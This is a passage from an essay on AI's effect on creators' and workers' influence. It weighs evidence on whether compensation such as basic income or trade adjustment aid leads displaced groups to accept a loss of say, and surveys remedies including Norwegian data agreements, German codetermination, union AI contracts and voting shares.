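AI-generated music can make up a much larger share of uploads than of listening. The streaming service Deezer reported in October 2026 that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which made up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1% to 3% of streams. Deezer also found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically because someone used bots to play the tracks and collect royalties. If 85% were also fraudulent in 2026, real listening to AI tracks would be about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

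AI can add large numbers of songs to a catalog without changing what most people hear, which can be some comfort to a musician who fears it has already taken her audience.

However, the comparison makes the gap look larger than it is. Uploads are all new, while listeners also play songs from the past 60 years, and most new songs by people get few plays too. It would be fairer to compare an AI track with a song an unknown human musician uploaded the same day. Deezer's figures also count only entirely AI-generated tracks, so they exclude songs for which a person wrote the words and a program did the rest.

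The share is also low because Deezer labels AI tracks and leaves them out of its recommendations. Another service could do the opposite, and would have a reason to if it generated the music itself and so owed no royalties on it. Musicians' ability to keep their audience therefore depends partly on decisions that streaming companies can reverse. Neither a royalty nor a right to withhold one's voice gives a musician any say in what the service recommends.

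Share of attention is an imperfect measure of influence. A stream of rain sounds that helps someone sleep counts as much as a stream of a song she will remember all her life. If AI took over background music and little else, its share of streams could rise a good deal while people still wrote the songs that mattered most to listeners.

### Whether most creators had influence to lose

If most people who write, draw or play music have small audiences and seldom change anyone's mind, those displaced by AI lose their income and perhaps a job they loved, but almost no cultural influence. On this view, a royalty or an Irish-style payment would compensate the typical creator for nearly everything she lost, and only a few stars would have reason to want more.

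Most creators displaced by AI probably lose little cultural influence individually, but the small losses add up. Suppose a country has 1,000 novelists, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of writing a book that changes how people talk about marriage or war. On average, ten will. Nobody knows beforehand which ten, and the other novelists still contribute because readers find the ten by choosing among them all. If AI leaves only 200 people able to make a living as novelists, there will be two such books on average instead of ten. The public loses eight influential books by people, even though each of the 800 novelists who gave up lost only a 1% chance of writing one.

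AI systems might write the other eight, and readers might like them just as much. Whether that is a loss depends on who decides what goes into them. A thousand novelists disagree with one another, and none can make the others write differently. If a few companies supplied most stories, a change in how one of them trained its model could alter millions of stories at once.

A more optimistic reply is that AI lets many more people make things. A teenager who can't play an instrument or afford a studio can now release a song, so the number of people who contribute to culture might grow even as the number of professionals falls. She would gain influence if she made the important choices and somebody heard the result, but both are uncertain. When she types one sentence and the program does everything else, most of the choices come from the program. Her song also competes with 90,000 other AI tracks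 that day.

Creators as a whole could also start to lose out before AI takes any of their audience. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop developing human skills that they expect machines to replace, which makes the replacement more likely. A 19-year-old who expects no career in illustration may not spend five years learning to draw, and a publisher may not train her. She has no book on the settlement's list, no replica to license and no catalog to earn royalties, and Ireland's lottery would not help her until she had become an artist.

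## Does compensation make people accept a loss of influence?

Hollywood's writers came out of their 2026 negotiations with a large sum for their health fund and, on AI training, only the right to ask for a meeting. They needed the money, and they might not have won more control by settling for less of it. Some critics of compensation nevertheless think that bargains like this do harm when they add up, because payments make people less likely to resist losing influence. This is the acceptance hypothesis. Set out in full, it goes like this:

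1. The groups that AI hurts first are the ones best able to organize.
2. Paying them lowers their demand for deeper changes, such as a say over how firms and governments use AI.
3. The wider public will not press that demand without them.
4. Delay makes influence harder to regain.

If all four claims hold, an early payment can make people better off and still deprive them of influence they would otherwise have won. This can happen without anyone planning it. A government may pay out of real concern, and a union may accept because its members have bills to pay.

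### Versions of the argument

The political scientist Frances Fox Piven and the sociologist Richard Cloward gave the idea its best-known form in *Regulating the Poor* (1971). *Ritualized Degradation in the Twenty-First Century* (Brisman, 2012) summarizes their argument that governments expand relief when mass unemployment leads to unrest, and cut it when the unrest passes, which pushes people back into low-paid work. On this account, national politicians in the 1960s needed the loyalty of Black voters who had moved to northern cities. Welfare payments were cheaper and easier to grant than changes in housing, schools and hiring, so the voters got money instead.

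Acemoglu (2019), in *Why Universal Basic Income might not be the answer*, compares a UBI to the "bread and circuses" of Roman and Byzantine emperors. He thinks it would keep people at home and distracted when they ought to be organizing. But the policies he prefers, which include more generous unemployment benefits, tax credits for low earners and better retraining, also provide mostly material help. He objects more to the origin of a UBI than to the payment itself. In his view, ordinary people won the British welfare state by protesting and making demands, whereas a UBI comes from above. A UBI that a mass movement had fought for would escape much of this criticism, and Acemoglu concedes that even one introduced from above might create "a new constituency to shake up the system of big-money politics".

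The economist David Ellerman takes a harsher view in *Universal Basic Income* (2021), which calls UBI a pacification program and asks whether it would have been a good thing in the American South before the Civil War, where an enslaved person with a monthly check would still have been enslaved.

Another version comes from the law and political economy movement, legal scholars who study how law distributes economic power. Liu, in *Beyond Redistribution*, accepts that a UBI would reduce inequality and help displaced workers. She objects that technology executives who propose it make displacement look inevitable, which leaves workers arguing over their share of the gains instead of over which tasks to automate. She gives the example of self-checkout machines, which stores adopted to save on wages by having customers do the work.

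Some of the executives' critics also want a UBI. Natalie Foster, who runs a group that campaigns for guaranteed income, told The New Republic (*The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love*) that a few powerful companies are shaping AI's future without regulation, and that social policy must accompany policy on concentrated markets. Michael Tubbs, who ran a cash pilot as mayor of Stockton, California, said that people harmed by AI should own a stake in it. Alondra Nelson, who helped draft the Biden administration's principles on AI, pointed out that nobody had asked the public whether it wanted a future without jobs.

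Piven and Cloward think money calms the people who receive it, while Liu thinks the promise of money changes what everyone argues about, even if no payment ever arrives. No country yet pays a UBI because of AI, so if compensation is already weakening resistance, it must mostly be doing so in the way Liu describes. Researchers have studied the effects of actual payments much more than the effects of promises.

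Liu also suggests that firms will automate more aggressively if they know the state will support the people they lay off. *The AI Layoff Trap* gives a reason to doubt this, since in its model a UBI leaves each firm's decision unchanged. If a firm isn't harmed by its former workers' hardship, relieving that hardship doesn't change its incentive to automate. Liu's point would hold if layoffs without a safety net provoked strikes or new laws that a safety net would prevent. Whether a safety net would prevent them depends on whether payment lowers people's demands.

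### Trade aid and the demand for tariffs

Some of the best evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). In 1976 shoe manufacturers asked for protection from imports, and five of the six members of the US International Trade Commission recommended tariffs or quotas. President Gerald Ford refused and instead offered the industry's workers quicker access to TAA.

Kim and Pelc (2021), in *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection*, examined whether this kind of substitution works. They found fewer demands for trade protection in US counties with a history of successful TAA petitions, after accounting for how badly imports had hit each county. The same pattern held within the steel industry alone. In Davis's model, protection preserves an industry's numbers and therefore its influence, so workers who stop asking for it give up some of their future power. The finding is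 close to what the acceptance hypothesis predicts.

A Cato Institute commentary points out that Kim and Pelc counted only demands for antidumping tariffs, which are duties on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices, so they would have missed any demands for other kinds of protection. It also cites research by the political scientist Stephanie Rickard, which found that 70% of the members of Congress who voted against freer trade also supported more spending on TAA.

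Fewer demands for protection may mean that people were satisfied with their compensation, or that fewer firms were left to make demands. Counties have successful TAA petitions because factories there have closed or shrunk, and closed factories do not lobby for tariffs. Accounting for the size of the import shock removes part of this problem, but two counties with the same shock can differ in how many firms survive it.

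Ford's offer did not settle the shoe dispute either. In 1977 his successor, Jimmy Carter, negotiated limits on shoe imports from Taiwan and South Korea.

*Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) looks at votes instead of tariffs. Between 2000 and 2004, President George W. Bush lost support where people had lost jobs to foreign competition, but he lost less where the government had certified more of the harmed workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA). The effect is small. According to Good Authority, a political science blog, trade-related job losses reduced Bush's national vote share by about 0.2 percentage points in 2004, or roughly 240,000 of 122 million votes. Even if compensation had reached everyone, it could have saved him at most a small multiple of that. Margalit also measured blame, which is only one reason to want more influence, so a voter who forgives a president may still want a say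 over trade policy.

### Compensation and populist voting

*Compensation, Austerity, and Populism*, by Foster and Frieden, examines a similar question about populist parties, which set ordinary people against a governing elite. It covers 189 elections in 17 Western European countries between 1990 and 2017. Countries that spent more on labor market programs tended to have weaker populist parties. A one-standard-deviation increase in this spending, a typical difference between elections in the sample, went with a fall in the predicted populist share from 10.5% to 7.2%.

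Income support accounted for the pattern, while spending on training and job placement had no clear relationship with populist votes. In survey data, a 20% cut in unemployment-adjusted labor market spending from its 1995 level was associated with a chance of voting populist about six percentage points higher. Foster and Frieden warn that governments set these policies for many reasons, so their results do not establish cause and effect.

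Other studies partly support this. Foster and Frieden cite Rickard's finding that compensation for jobs lost to globalization modestly reduced right-wing populism in France. *Does automation increase support for the far right?* (Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan, 2024) describes research by Daphne Halikiopoulou and Tim Vlandas, who found that higher unemployment did not help the far right in countries with generous benefits and strong job protection.

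For automation in particular, however, the political scientist Jane Gingrich found in 2019 that compensation had weak or inconsistent effects on how exposed workers voted, and might even have strengthened the far right. *Did state responses to automation matter for voters?*, a summary by the Institute for the Future of Work, explains her distinction between losing income, which tends to move voters to the left, and losing status, which moves them toward the populist right. Benefit payments replace some lost income but do little to restore status.

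The disagreement may come from who is voting. Jacobs and colleagues cite work by Thomas Kurer on Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, in which people who lost or left routine jobs were more likely to stop voting, while those who still had such jobs were more likely to turn to the populist right. Unemployment benefits go to the first group, so they cannot do much about the anger of people who still have jobs but fear losing them. The prospect of benefits might reassure these workers, but it could also confirm their fear, because the payment assumes they will lose their place.

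None of this work measures whether people want a say over the decisions that affect them. A fall in populist voting might mean that people have accepted their loss of influence, or that they trust the existing parties to represent them. Jacobs and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Toon Van Overbeke, which found that people voted against governments less where workers' representatives had negotiated how automation happened. Giving people a say can calm them too, so calm voters are not proof that compensation has made people accept a loss of influence.

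The American cash trial comes closer to a direct test. Recipients' political activity did not change, though it should have fallen if money pacified people. This is evidence against Acemoglu's view that payments distract recipients, at least for small, temporary payments to people who had not just lost an occupation.

### Whether workers would take the money

In survey experiments with about 7,500 Americans, *On Paying Workers to Stop Working* (Pelc, 2025) asked respondents whether they would stop working if they kept their full wage. A quarter refused. Respondents were more willing to halve their hours than to stop working, even though both offers left their pay unchanged. They also preferred money from their former employer to money from the government.

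The refusals suggest that many people value something in work besides the wage, as we would expect from Goodin's distinction between the two kinds of compensation. But three-quarters did not refuse outright, and workers in occupations threatened by automation or offshoring were more willing than others to accept and identified less with their jobs. Pelc expects resistance to buyouts to fall over time, and describes a "bittersweet spot" when workers are willing to leave and the public still gains a lot from their leaving.

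This is some of the most worrying evidence available on the acceptance hypothesis. If people detach themselves from an occupation as it declines, they may accept little money to give it up just as AI is about to replace them. However, Pelc asked what people would accept for their jobs, and respondents may have thought little about their influence. A truck driver who happily takes a wage for staying at home could still object if the trucking company bought her vote.

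### When money hardens resistance

Money can also make people less willing to accept a loss. In 1993 Switzerland was considering a nuclear waste store near the village of Wolfenschiessen. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reported that about 51% of the residents surveyed would accept it. When interviewers added that the state would pay every resident a yearly sum, support fell to about 25%. Offering more money did not help.

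Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Eichenberger (1996) attribute the fall partly to a dislike of bribes and partly to a loss of public spirit. Someone who would accept the waste because it has to go somewhere may be less willing once she is offered money to agree. But they also argue that compensation can eventually win a community over. Wolfenschiessen voted for the project in 1994, with compensation on offer, but voters in the surrounding canton blocked it in 1995 and again in 2002. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports a 2023 survey in which 71% of Swiss people supported a reward for whichever region takes the waste, as long as it was not excessive.

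The comparison with AI is imperfect because the villagers began with a sense of civic duty that money could displace, while few people feel a duty to let a machine replace them. Paying a laid-off designer would therefore not crowd out public spirit in the same way.

What voters learn from payments for displaced workers may better explain a backlash against them. Kim and Gulotty (2024), in *Electoral Rewards and Punishments for Trade Compensation*, argue that voters take a compensation program as a sign that something has harmed people. They found that TAA hurt the governing party in places that imports had barely touched, where the program gave voters new information. A government that started an AI dividend while unemployment was low might alarm people in the same way. So might executives who say that everyone will need a universal high income. Liu fears that such talk makes people resigned,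 but it could also turn them against the companies.

People react more strongly when a deal involves something they hold sacred. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues surveyed Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. Each deal required them to give up something important, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some respondents held that thing sacred, meaning they would not trade it for any benefit. When the deal also offered money, these respondents became angrier and more supportive of violence. They softened when the other side made a painful symbolic concession of its own. Money made the deal more attractive to the other respondents.

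*What Sustains Wars*, a 2025 review of related research, concludes that attempts to buy off committed fighters could backfire. This fits the Sioux refusal of payment for the Black Hills. The finding applies less clearly to a seat on a staff committee or a share in a government's tax base, which most people do not regard as sacred. Most may never have thought about their share in the tax base at all, and an offer of money for something they hardly know they have is unlikely to insult them.

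Some people do feel this way about farming. In 2022 the Dutch government offered to buy out thousands of livestock farmers for more than their farms were worth, as part of a plan to halve nitrogen emissions by 2030. Farmers protested across the country, and one, quoted by Pelc, said, "I don't want a bag of money from the government." The following year a new farmers' party won the provincial elections and became the largest party in the Dutch senate. The farmers gained influence by refusing, but many had been protesting against the cuts themselves since 2019, so the offer may not have made them angrier. An earlier poll found that 40% would leave farming for the right price.

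### Bismarck's insurance

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, tried to buy off the workers' movement. In 1878 his government banned most activities of the socialist party and the trade unions. During the 1880s it introduced health, accident and old-age insurance for workers. Bismarck hoped to make poor people conservative and leave the socialists with nobody to recruit. Jacobin's *Why the Early German Socialists Opposed the World’s First Modern Welfare State* (2019) describes the insurance laws as an attempt to undercut the workers' movement.

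The socialists voted against the insurance laws, and their support grew anyway. They won 6.1% of the vote in 1881 and 19.7% in 1890, when they became the largest party by votes. Germany was industrializing, so the party might have grown whatever Bismarck did. Kersting (2025), in *Bismarck's Welfare State and the Socialists*, separates the effect of the insurance from that of industrialization by comparing constituencies. About 35% of blue-collar workers already had health insurance through miners' guilds or factory funds, and the 1883 law extended it to the rest, so some constituencies gained far more newly insured workers than others.

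Kersting compared these constituencies over seven elections, allowing for their shares of blue-collar workers. The socialist vote rose more where more people had gained insurance. If a constituency had one standard deviation more newly insured workers, its socialist vote rose by an extra amount equal to about 80% of the average increase between the elections just before and just after the reform. The parties in Bismarck's coalition tended to lose votes.

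Workers seem to have credited the socialists with the reforms. Bismarck told parliament that even the modest reforms so far would not exist if people were not afraid of social democracy, and the party quoted him in its campaigns. The head of police reported that workers believed the party's claim that it had brought about the reforms. Piven and Cloward would agree that fear produced the insurance, but the people who received it did not become placid.

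Payment may still have changed what the party asked for. Kersting finds suggestive evidence that the party became more moderate, with its members of parliament favoring compromise over revolution, and that this helped it keep voters' trust on social reform. *Worker and the Welfare State in Imperial Germany* (2008) reports that by 1914 tens of thousands of workers and social democrats held posts in the insurance funds, labor courts and similar bodies. Historians who think Bismarck succeeded in the long run point out that the party supported the First World War and that Imperial Germany had no socialist revolution.

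Whether this counts as accepting a loss of influence depends on what workers would have won by revolution, which nobody can know. The posts gave workers a small but real say over the insurance. But in 1890 the party won 19.7% of the vote and only 35 of 397 seats, in a parliament that could not choose the chancellor.

Bismarck's insurance is also a poor test of a generous UBI. Employees paid two-thirds of the contributions for health insurance, and sick pay was barely enough to live on. A defender of the acceptance hypothesis could reply that the insurance gave workers too little to win their acceptance.

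### Whether the first to lose are the best organized

The hypothesis is about groups that can fight a loss of influence but would accept payment instead. Screenwriters, actors and dockworkers can fight because they have unions, they saw AI or automation coming, and they could stop work.

But many of those losing work by late 2026 are young people whom firms never hired, and they seldom organize. Earlier automation followed a similar pattern. British research cited by Jacobs and colleagues found that 64.5% of workers in routine occupations stayed in them during the study and only 3.4% ended up unemployed, so these occupations shrank mainly because fewer people entered them.

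Automation also seems to discourage people from taking part in politics more than trade does. As American factories installed more industrial robots, turnout in presidential elections fell by an estimated one million votes over eight years, while competition from Chinese imports did not reduce it. In Kurer's study, people who had lost or left routine jobs were 6% to 15% more likely to abstain. Jacobs and colleagues note that exposure to automation can reduce the political engagement of lower-paid workers unless they are in a highly unionized environment.

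The evidence therefore supports the claim about organized losers only for a minority of the people affected. The rest were not going to campaign, so compensation can't be what stops them. This weakens the hypothesis, but it also gives little reason to hope that people will regain influence by their own efforts.

### Whether anyone else would take up the demand

Unions influence at least their own members' views on economic policy. In a draft paper, *Bureaucratic Constraints on Embedded Liberalism*, Balcazar and Lee (2024) studied what happened when officials were slow to process Trade Adjustment Assistance petitions. The law allows 40 days, but the average in 2009 was 153. Some officials are habitually slower than others, and petitions are assigned to them more or less at random, so the researchers could compare districts that differed mainly in how slow their assigned officials were.

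Balcazar and Lee used surveys of more than 200,000 people between 2006 and 2016 and found that delays made union members less supportive of trade and redistribution but did not affect the views of people outside unions. The effect was larger where unions were stronger, which suggests that members learned about the problem from their union. They also cite research showing that members of the United Auto Workers changed their minds about a trade deal with South Korea after the union's leaders did.

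If a union's leaders accepted a payment and stopped opposing automation, many members would probably follow. There is good evidence for this, but much less that the wider public would then give up. Two findings suggest it might: turnout fell across whole counties after right-to-work laws weakened unions, and Congress has done little about AI even though most Americans favor more regulation in surveys. But the public can fail to get what it wants without giving up. Campaigns over smoking, pollution and drunk driving won laws without a strong union of victims behind them, often because doctors, parents or nonprofit groups took the lead. Groups such as Bores's Who Decides could do the same for AI, whether or not displaced workers took part.

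The results on TAA delays also suggest that compensation calms people only if it works well. A slow program could leave a union angrier than no program would. *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, 2026) recommends that any help for people who lose their jobs to AI arrive quickly.

### Whether delay makes influence harder to regain

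The claim about delay rests more on theory than on evidence. The theory comes mainly from Davis's model of shrinking industries and Kulveit and colleagues' argument that one loss of influence speeds up others.

American welfare is a partial precedent. Piven and Cloward argued that governments cut relief when the poor stop causing trouble. In 1996, long after the protests of the 1960s had ended, Congress replaced the main cash program for poor families with one that had work requirements and a five-year limit. But the pattern is not always consistent. Total US spending on social welfare rose from 13.7% of national output in 1969 to 18.5% in 1988, a period with no riots on the scale of the 1960s.

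The theory is also hard to test. Brisman notes that governments cut relief after the 2008 financial crisis despite high unemployment, and suggests there may not have been enough unrest to make them expand it. Unless somebody says in advance how much unrest is enough, the theory fits either outcome. Brisman also lists a 1979 article by Robert Albritton, who used data on the 1960s to dispute the claim that unrest had led the government to expand welfare.

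German workers waited a long time for political influence without losing their chance to gain it. Prussia, the largest German state, gave richer taxpayers' votes more weight until 1918, 35 years after the health insurance law. When the old system collapsed at the end of the First World War, the Social Democrats took over the government. The workers' position had improved during the wait because industry needed more of them every decade and the army needed them too.

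AI could reverse that trend, since each year of waiting might leave firms and governments with less need for people. Delay would then harm people, whether or not they had been compensated, because their influence comes from being needed. If AI turns out to complement most workers, delay might do them little harm. People who disagree about which outcome is more likely will therefore disagree about the risk of accepting money now.

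### A payment as a strike fund

Supporters of UBI argue that compensation could help people resist a loss of influence rather than accept it. The sociologist Erik Olin Wright argued in a 2006 essay, "Basic Income as a Socialist Project", that an unconditional income would strengthen workers, partly because it would act as a strike fund that never ran out. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, in *Real Freedom for All* (1995), defended UBI as a way to give people the means, and not just the permission, to do what they might want to do. Someone with an unconditional income could, for example, spend an unpaid year organizing tenants or running for the city council.

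In Brazil, unemployment benefits made some laid-off workers more likely to join a political party or run for office, which fits the idea that payment frees time for politics. The American cash trial found no such effect.

How well a UBI works as a strike fund depends on how much of the strikers' work the employer can do without them. Suppose 500 workers each need $2,500 a month to live on and have $4,000 in savings. Their savings would let them strike for 48 days. With a UBI of $1,000 a month, they would draw only $1,500 a month from savings and could strike for 80 days. If the strike costs the company $200,000 a day, the most it could lose rises from $9.6 million to $16 million.

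Now suppose AI can do 70% of the strikers' work. The daily loss falls to $60,000, and an 80-day strike costs the company $4.8 million, half of what the workers could have threatened before AI, without a UBI. In this example, the UBI makes up for AI as long as AI can do less than 40% of the work. Beyond that point, the workers are weaker than they were before AI, but still stronger than they would be with AI and no UBI.

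Payments can also give people something to organize around. Five years before publishing *Regulating the Poor*, Piven and Cloward called in *The Weight of the Poor* (1966) for a campaign to sign up so many poor people for welfare that the resulting crisis would force Washington to end poverty by law. A draft of the article, Cloward and Piven's *Organizing the Poor* (1966), named a guaranteed minimum income as the goal and noted that millions of people were not getting the welfare they could claim. According to Phenomenal World (2020), the National Welfare Rights Organization, which Piven helped found, had more than 20,000 paying members and 540 local groups by the end of the 1960s.

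Welfare recipients who organized had little money, and few had an employer to strike against, yet they gained influence over national welfare policy. Retirees defending their pensions are a larger example. These cases suggest that regular payments can help create a political movement as well as calm one. But both movements organized mainly around the payments themselves. A universal basic income (UBI) lobby might likewise protect the UBI effectively but show no interest in who controls AI. In that case, the hypothesis that compensation makes people accept a loss of influence would be partly right.

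### What each side needs to be true

The acceptance hypothesis is true only if all four of its claims are. If each claim has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the hypothesis has about a 41% chance. At 60% each, it has about a 13% chance. A weaker version is that compensation leads some organized groups to settle for money when they could have won a say. The evidence on trade aid, though indirect, makes this fairly plausible.

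The full version is right only if unions and guilds are the main source of pressure for a say over AI, payment ends that pressure rather than redirecting it, and no other campaigners take their place. AI would also have to reduce people's leverage so quickly that a later campaign, perhaps ten years on, would have little left to bargain with. Bismarck's Germany partly met the condition about unions and guilds, but not the one about shrinking leverage.

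Wright's and Van Parijs's arguments depend on recipients having some leverage that the money can support. The payment would have to start while employers still depended on people's work, or while politicians still competed hard for their votes, and be secure enough that recipients could protest without fear of losing it. Recipients would also need organizations with aims beyond the payment, since the American cash trial suggests that money alone doesn't create them.

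Both sides could be right about different periods. A payment that starts while people can still strike gives them more time to hold out for a say, but the same payment twenty years later might reach people who can no longer use that time to win one. If so, the hypothesis would apply mainly to payments that start only after a great deal of displacement, such as Bores's AI Dividend.

A better test would ask workers in an exposed occupation to choose between a payment and a smaller payment that came with a vote on how their employer used AI. Researchers could vary the amounts, then ask the workers who took the larger payment whether they still wanted the vote. Pelc's surveys come close, but they offered people money for leaving their work and no say in whether that work should end.

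## Remedies designed to give people a say

In 2026, Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea faced a choice between money and a say in the company's use of robots. Hyundai planned to put Atlas, a humanoid robot built by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, on its production lines, and the union said it would reject any robots there without workers' agreement. It held 60 hours of strikes, which may have cost Hyundai 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion) in sales. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Hyundai Motor wage talks end in tentative deal as attention turns*, the settlement gave each member a package the union valued at 40.84 million won (about $29,000), including 15 shares in the company. Hyundai also agreed to hire 500 production workers, share its plans for new technology openly, and work with the union on the changes that follow.

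The reported terms do not let the union block the use of robots, yet 61.55% of the members who voted approved the deal, according to The Straits Times' *Hyundai Motor’s South Korean union approves wage deal* (2026). Members appear to have traded influence over robots for money, but the union may never have expected a veto, because the strikes were also about bonuses and both sides had accepted that the company needed robots.

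People can gain a say by bargaining over technology. They could also gain one through company shares that carry votes, AI systems they can use for their own purposes, or citizens' assemblies.

### Norway's data agreements

Norwegian unions won rights over new technology half a century ago. In 1971 the Iron and Metal Workers' Union started a research project with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped design the programming language Simula. The researchers began by writing studies of factory control systems, but Nygaard worried that shop stewards would never read them. The team then redefined a "result" as any action by the union that gave its members more influence over computer systems at work. Four local branches studied their own factories, using a textbook the team had written for them.

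In 1974 the union branch at Viking-Askim, which made car tires, asked Nygaard for help when the company wanted a new computer system. *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions* (Elgsaas and Hegna, 2009) calls the outcome the world's first data agreement. Employees gained the right to receive information and to take part in designing, introducing and using the system. Within a year, the national union confederation and the employers' organization agreed on a general framework. The Working Environment Act of 1977 extended similar rights to every enterprise in Norway and stated that workers "shall take part in designing" systems for planning and carrying out their work.

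The law has wide reach because it covers people whose workplaces have no union. It has also been secure, since Norway's current working environment law still contains the provision. It gives people limited say, however, because someone who takes part in designing a system cannot necessarily refuse it. When Nygaard listed the main rights in technology agreements for a New Zealand audience in 1980, he named information, retraining and participation in development, but not a veto, according to the newspaper report *Agreements on new technology ‘still few’*.

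Elgsaas and Hegna credit union involvement for how little conflict there was when computers arrived in Norwegian workplaces. Elgsaas sat on the steering committee of Nygaard's project, so he is a sympathetic source, and there may also have been little conflict because the early systems threatened few jobs. The timing is more instructive. The unions, which had close ties to the governing Labour Party, turned a local agreement into a national law within three years, while employers still needed union members.

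### What German workers can decide

German law gives workers a stronger say over some uses of technology. Workers in any establishment with at least five employees may elect a works council, which has the right to decide jointly with management on working hours, leave schedules and monitoring. An employer that wants to use software to track how fast people work therefore needs the council's agreement. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair decides.

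The council has less power when the employer wants to replace people. Before a major change, the employer must negotiate with the council over whether and how to go ahead. The council cannot block the change, but it can force the employer to accept a "social plan", which usually provides severance pay. German workers therefore have an enforceable right to compensation for displacement, but only a right to be consulted about the displacement itself.

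Workers also elect members of the supervisory boards that appoint and monitor top managers. They fill a third of the seats in companies with 500 to 2,000 employees and half in larger ones, where shareholders keep a tie-breaking vote. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining used a 1994 reform to measure the effects of the one-third rule. Stock corporations founded before August 10 of that year had to keep worker representatives, while those founded afterward had to have them only if they grew past 500 employees. The two groups were otherwise similar, so later differences should come from the board seats.

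Companies with worker representatives paid about the same as those without. Jäger and Schoefer (2026), in *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, report that the results rule out a wage effect larger than about 4%. American union members, by comparison, typically earn 10% to 20% more than comparable workers. Companies with worker representatives also did not invest less, although some economists had predicted they would. In Finland, which introduced board representation for firms with at least 150 employees in 1991, the effects on wages were small and positive. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2021), in *What Does Codetermination Do?*, found no effect of such reforms on economic outcomes or the quality of industrial relations at the country level.

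Wages are an indirect measure of influence, and workers may have used their seats to win things that don't appear in payroll records, such as notice of a plant closure. But Jäger and Schoefer explain part of the result more simply. Worker representatives are almost always in the minority, so shareholders can outvote them. They add that many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, so formal rights may add little. On this evidence, a German board seat is secure and lets its holders state their views, but it seldom lets them change a decision that shareholders care about.

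### What unions have won on AI

In the United States, the most detailed agreement on AI outside the creative industries is between Kaiser Permanente, a nonprofit health insurer and hospital operator, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. Kochan, Kelly and Minster, who observed the talks, describe the result in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) as the first comprehensive effort by a major healthcare employer and its unions to bring workers into every stage of decisions about AI. Kochan had presented both sides with a framework for doing this before they started bargaining, so the study partly assesses his own idea.

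Kaiser's management and the unions spent more than 150 hours on AI, and they disagreed most about when workers should become involved. The unions wanted to take part from the moment somebody defined a problem that AI might solve. Management replied that many discussions at that stage were confidential, and that Kaiser made technology decisions in too many places for this to work. Few of the managers who choose Kaiser's technology took part in the talks, and some union members wondered who made the decisions.

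Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) sets up a task force of five union and five management members, which shares information, discusses planned systems and makes recommendations. More than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers can also suggest uses for AI. Kaiser has to tell a union about any new AI that monitors productivity or performance. The text gives neither the task force nor the teams the power to stop or delay a system, though local unions keep their existing right to bargain over its effects.

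After two strikes over pay, one of them four weeks long, Kaiser announced in February 2026 that it would no longer negotiate nationally with the Alliance. It still agreed to attach the AI terms to each local contract. That is encouraging, but the terms may have survived partly because they required so little of Kaiser.

Unlike Kaiser's staff, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts can hold their employers to a definite limit on automation until their contract expires in 2030. The contract rules out fully automated terminals and equipment, and employers must consult the union much earlier when they plan to buy technology, according to Supply Chain Dive. Fortune (2025) reported that ports gained more freedom to introduce other new machines but must hire workers when they do. The contract published by the employers' group, USMX (2026), also sets up a New Technology Committee.

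Some public employees have won job protection. After a four-day strike in February 2026, San Francisco's school district agreed not to use AI to replace union members or their work, according to ZNetwork's *A Parent’s Eye View of an Educator’s Strike*, an opinion piece by a supporter. Oakland's city workers voted by 94.1% in October to authorize a strike. According to newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία* (2026), the city then agreed to retrain or transfer people whose jobs automation threatens instead of laying them off. At Eastern Illinois University, a clause quoted by the teachers' union AFT (2026) forbids layoffs "as a direct result" of using generative AI.

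Under the Illinois clause, the university cannot lay off a lecturer because software can grade her students' essays. But it does not have to replace her if she retires, and most of the losses so far have come from employers hiring fewer people. The San Francisco clause covers the work as well as the people who do it, so it should also protect a 23-year-old who has not yet applied for a teaching job.

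Hospital workers in Ontario could not even get advance notice of AI use. In August, an arbitration board refused their union's request on behalf of 14,000 workers, calling it too "onerous" for hospitals to report every planned use of AI, according to Global News' *Ontario public-sector unions push province for workplace AI safeguards*. The dispute went to arbitrators because Ontario law bars hospital workers from striking. The groups that could stop work did better than the hospital workers, but a handful of cases cannot prove much.

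### Shares that carry votes

Shareholders do not need to work for a company to influence it, so ownership could give displaced people a say after they have lost their jobs. Paolo Natali argues for ownership on these grounds in *Who Should Own the Robots?*, an essay in The New Republic. Natali thinks AI eliminates jobs before workers come to see themselves as a group, so they cannot unionize in time. He also considers retraining and checks only a "temporary salve".

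Owning shares in a company doesn't necessarily bring control over it, however. Suppose an AI company has 100 million shares. Its founders hold 20 million with ten votes each, and other investors hold 80 million ordinary shares with one vote each. The founders have 200 million of the 280 million votes. If a public fund buys 10 million ordinary shares, it gets 10% of the profits but only 3.6% of the votes. Meta and Alphabet both have founders' shares with ten votes each.

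| What the public fund holds | Fund's share of profits | Fund's share of votes | Founders' share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million existing ordinary shares | 10% | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| All 80 million ordinary shares | 80% | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| 100 million newly issued ordinary shares | 50% | 26.3% | 52.6% |
| The same, but founders' shares carry one vote each | 50% | 50% | 10% |

Senator Sanders proposes a fund that would take half the equity, but the founders would still outvote it if it received ordinary shares and they kept their ten votes per share. To gain control, the fund would need shares with more votes, or a law that removed the founders' advantage. The warrant-like stakes that Bores proposed would carry no votes until the government used them to buy shares.

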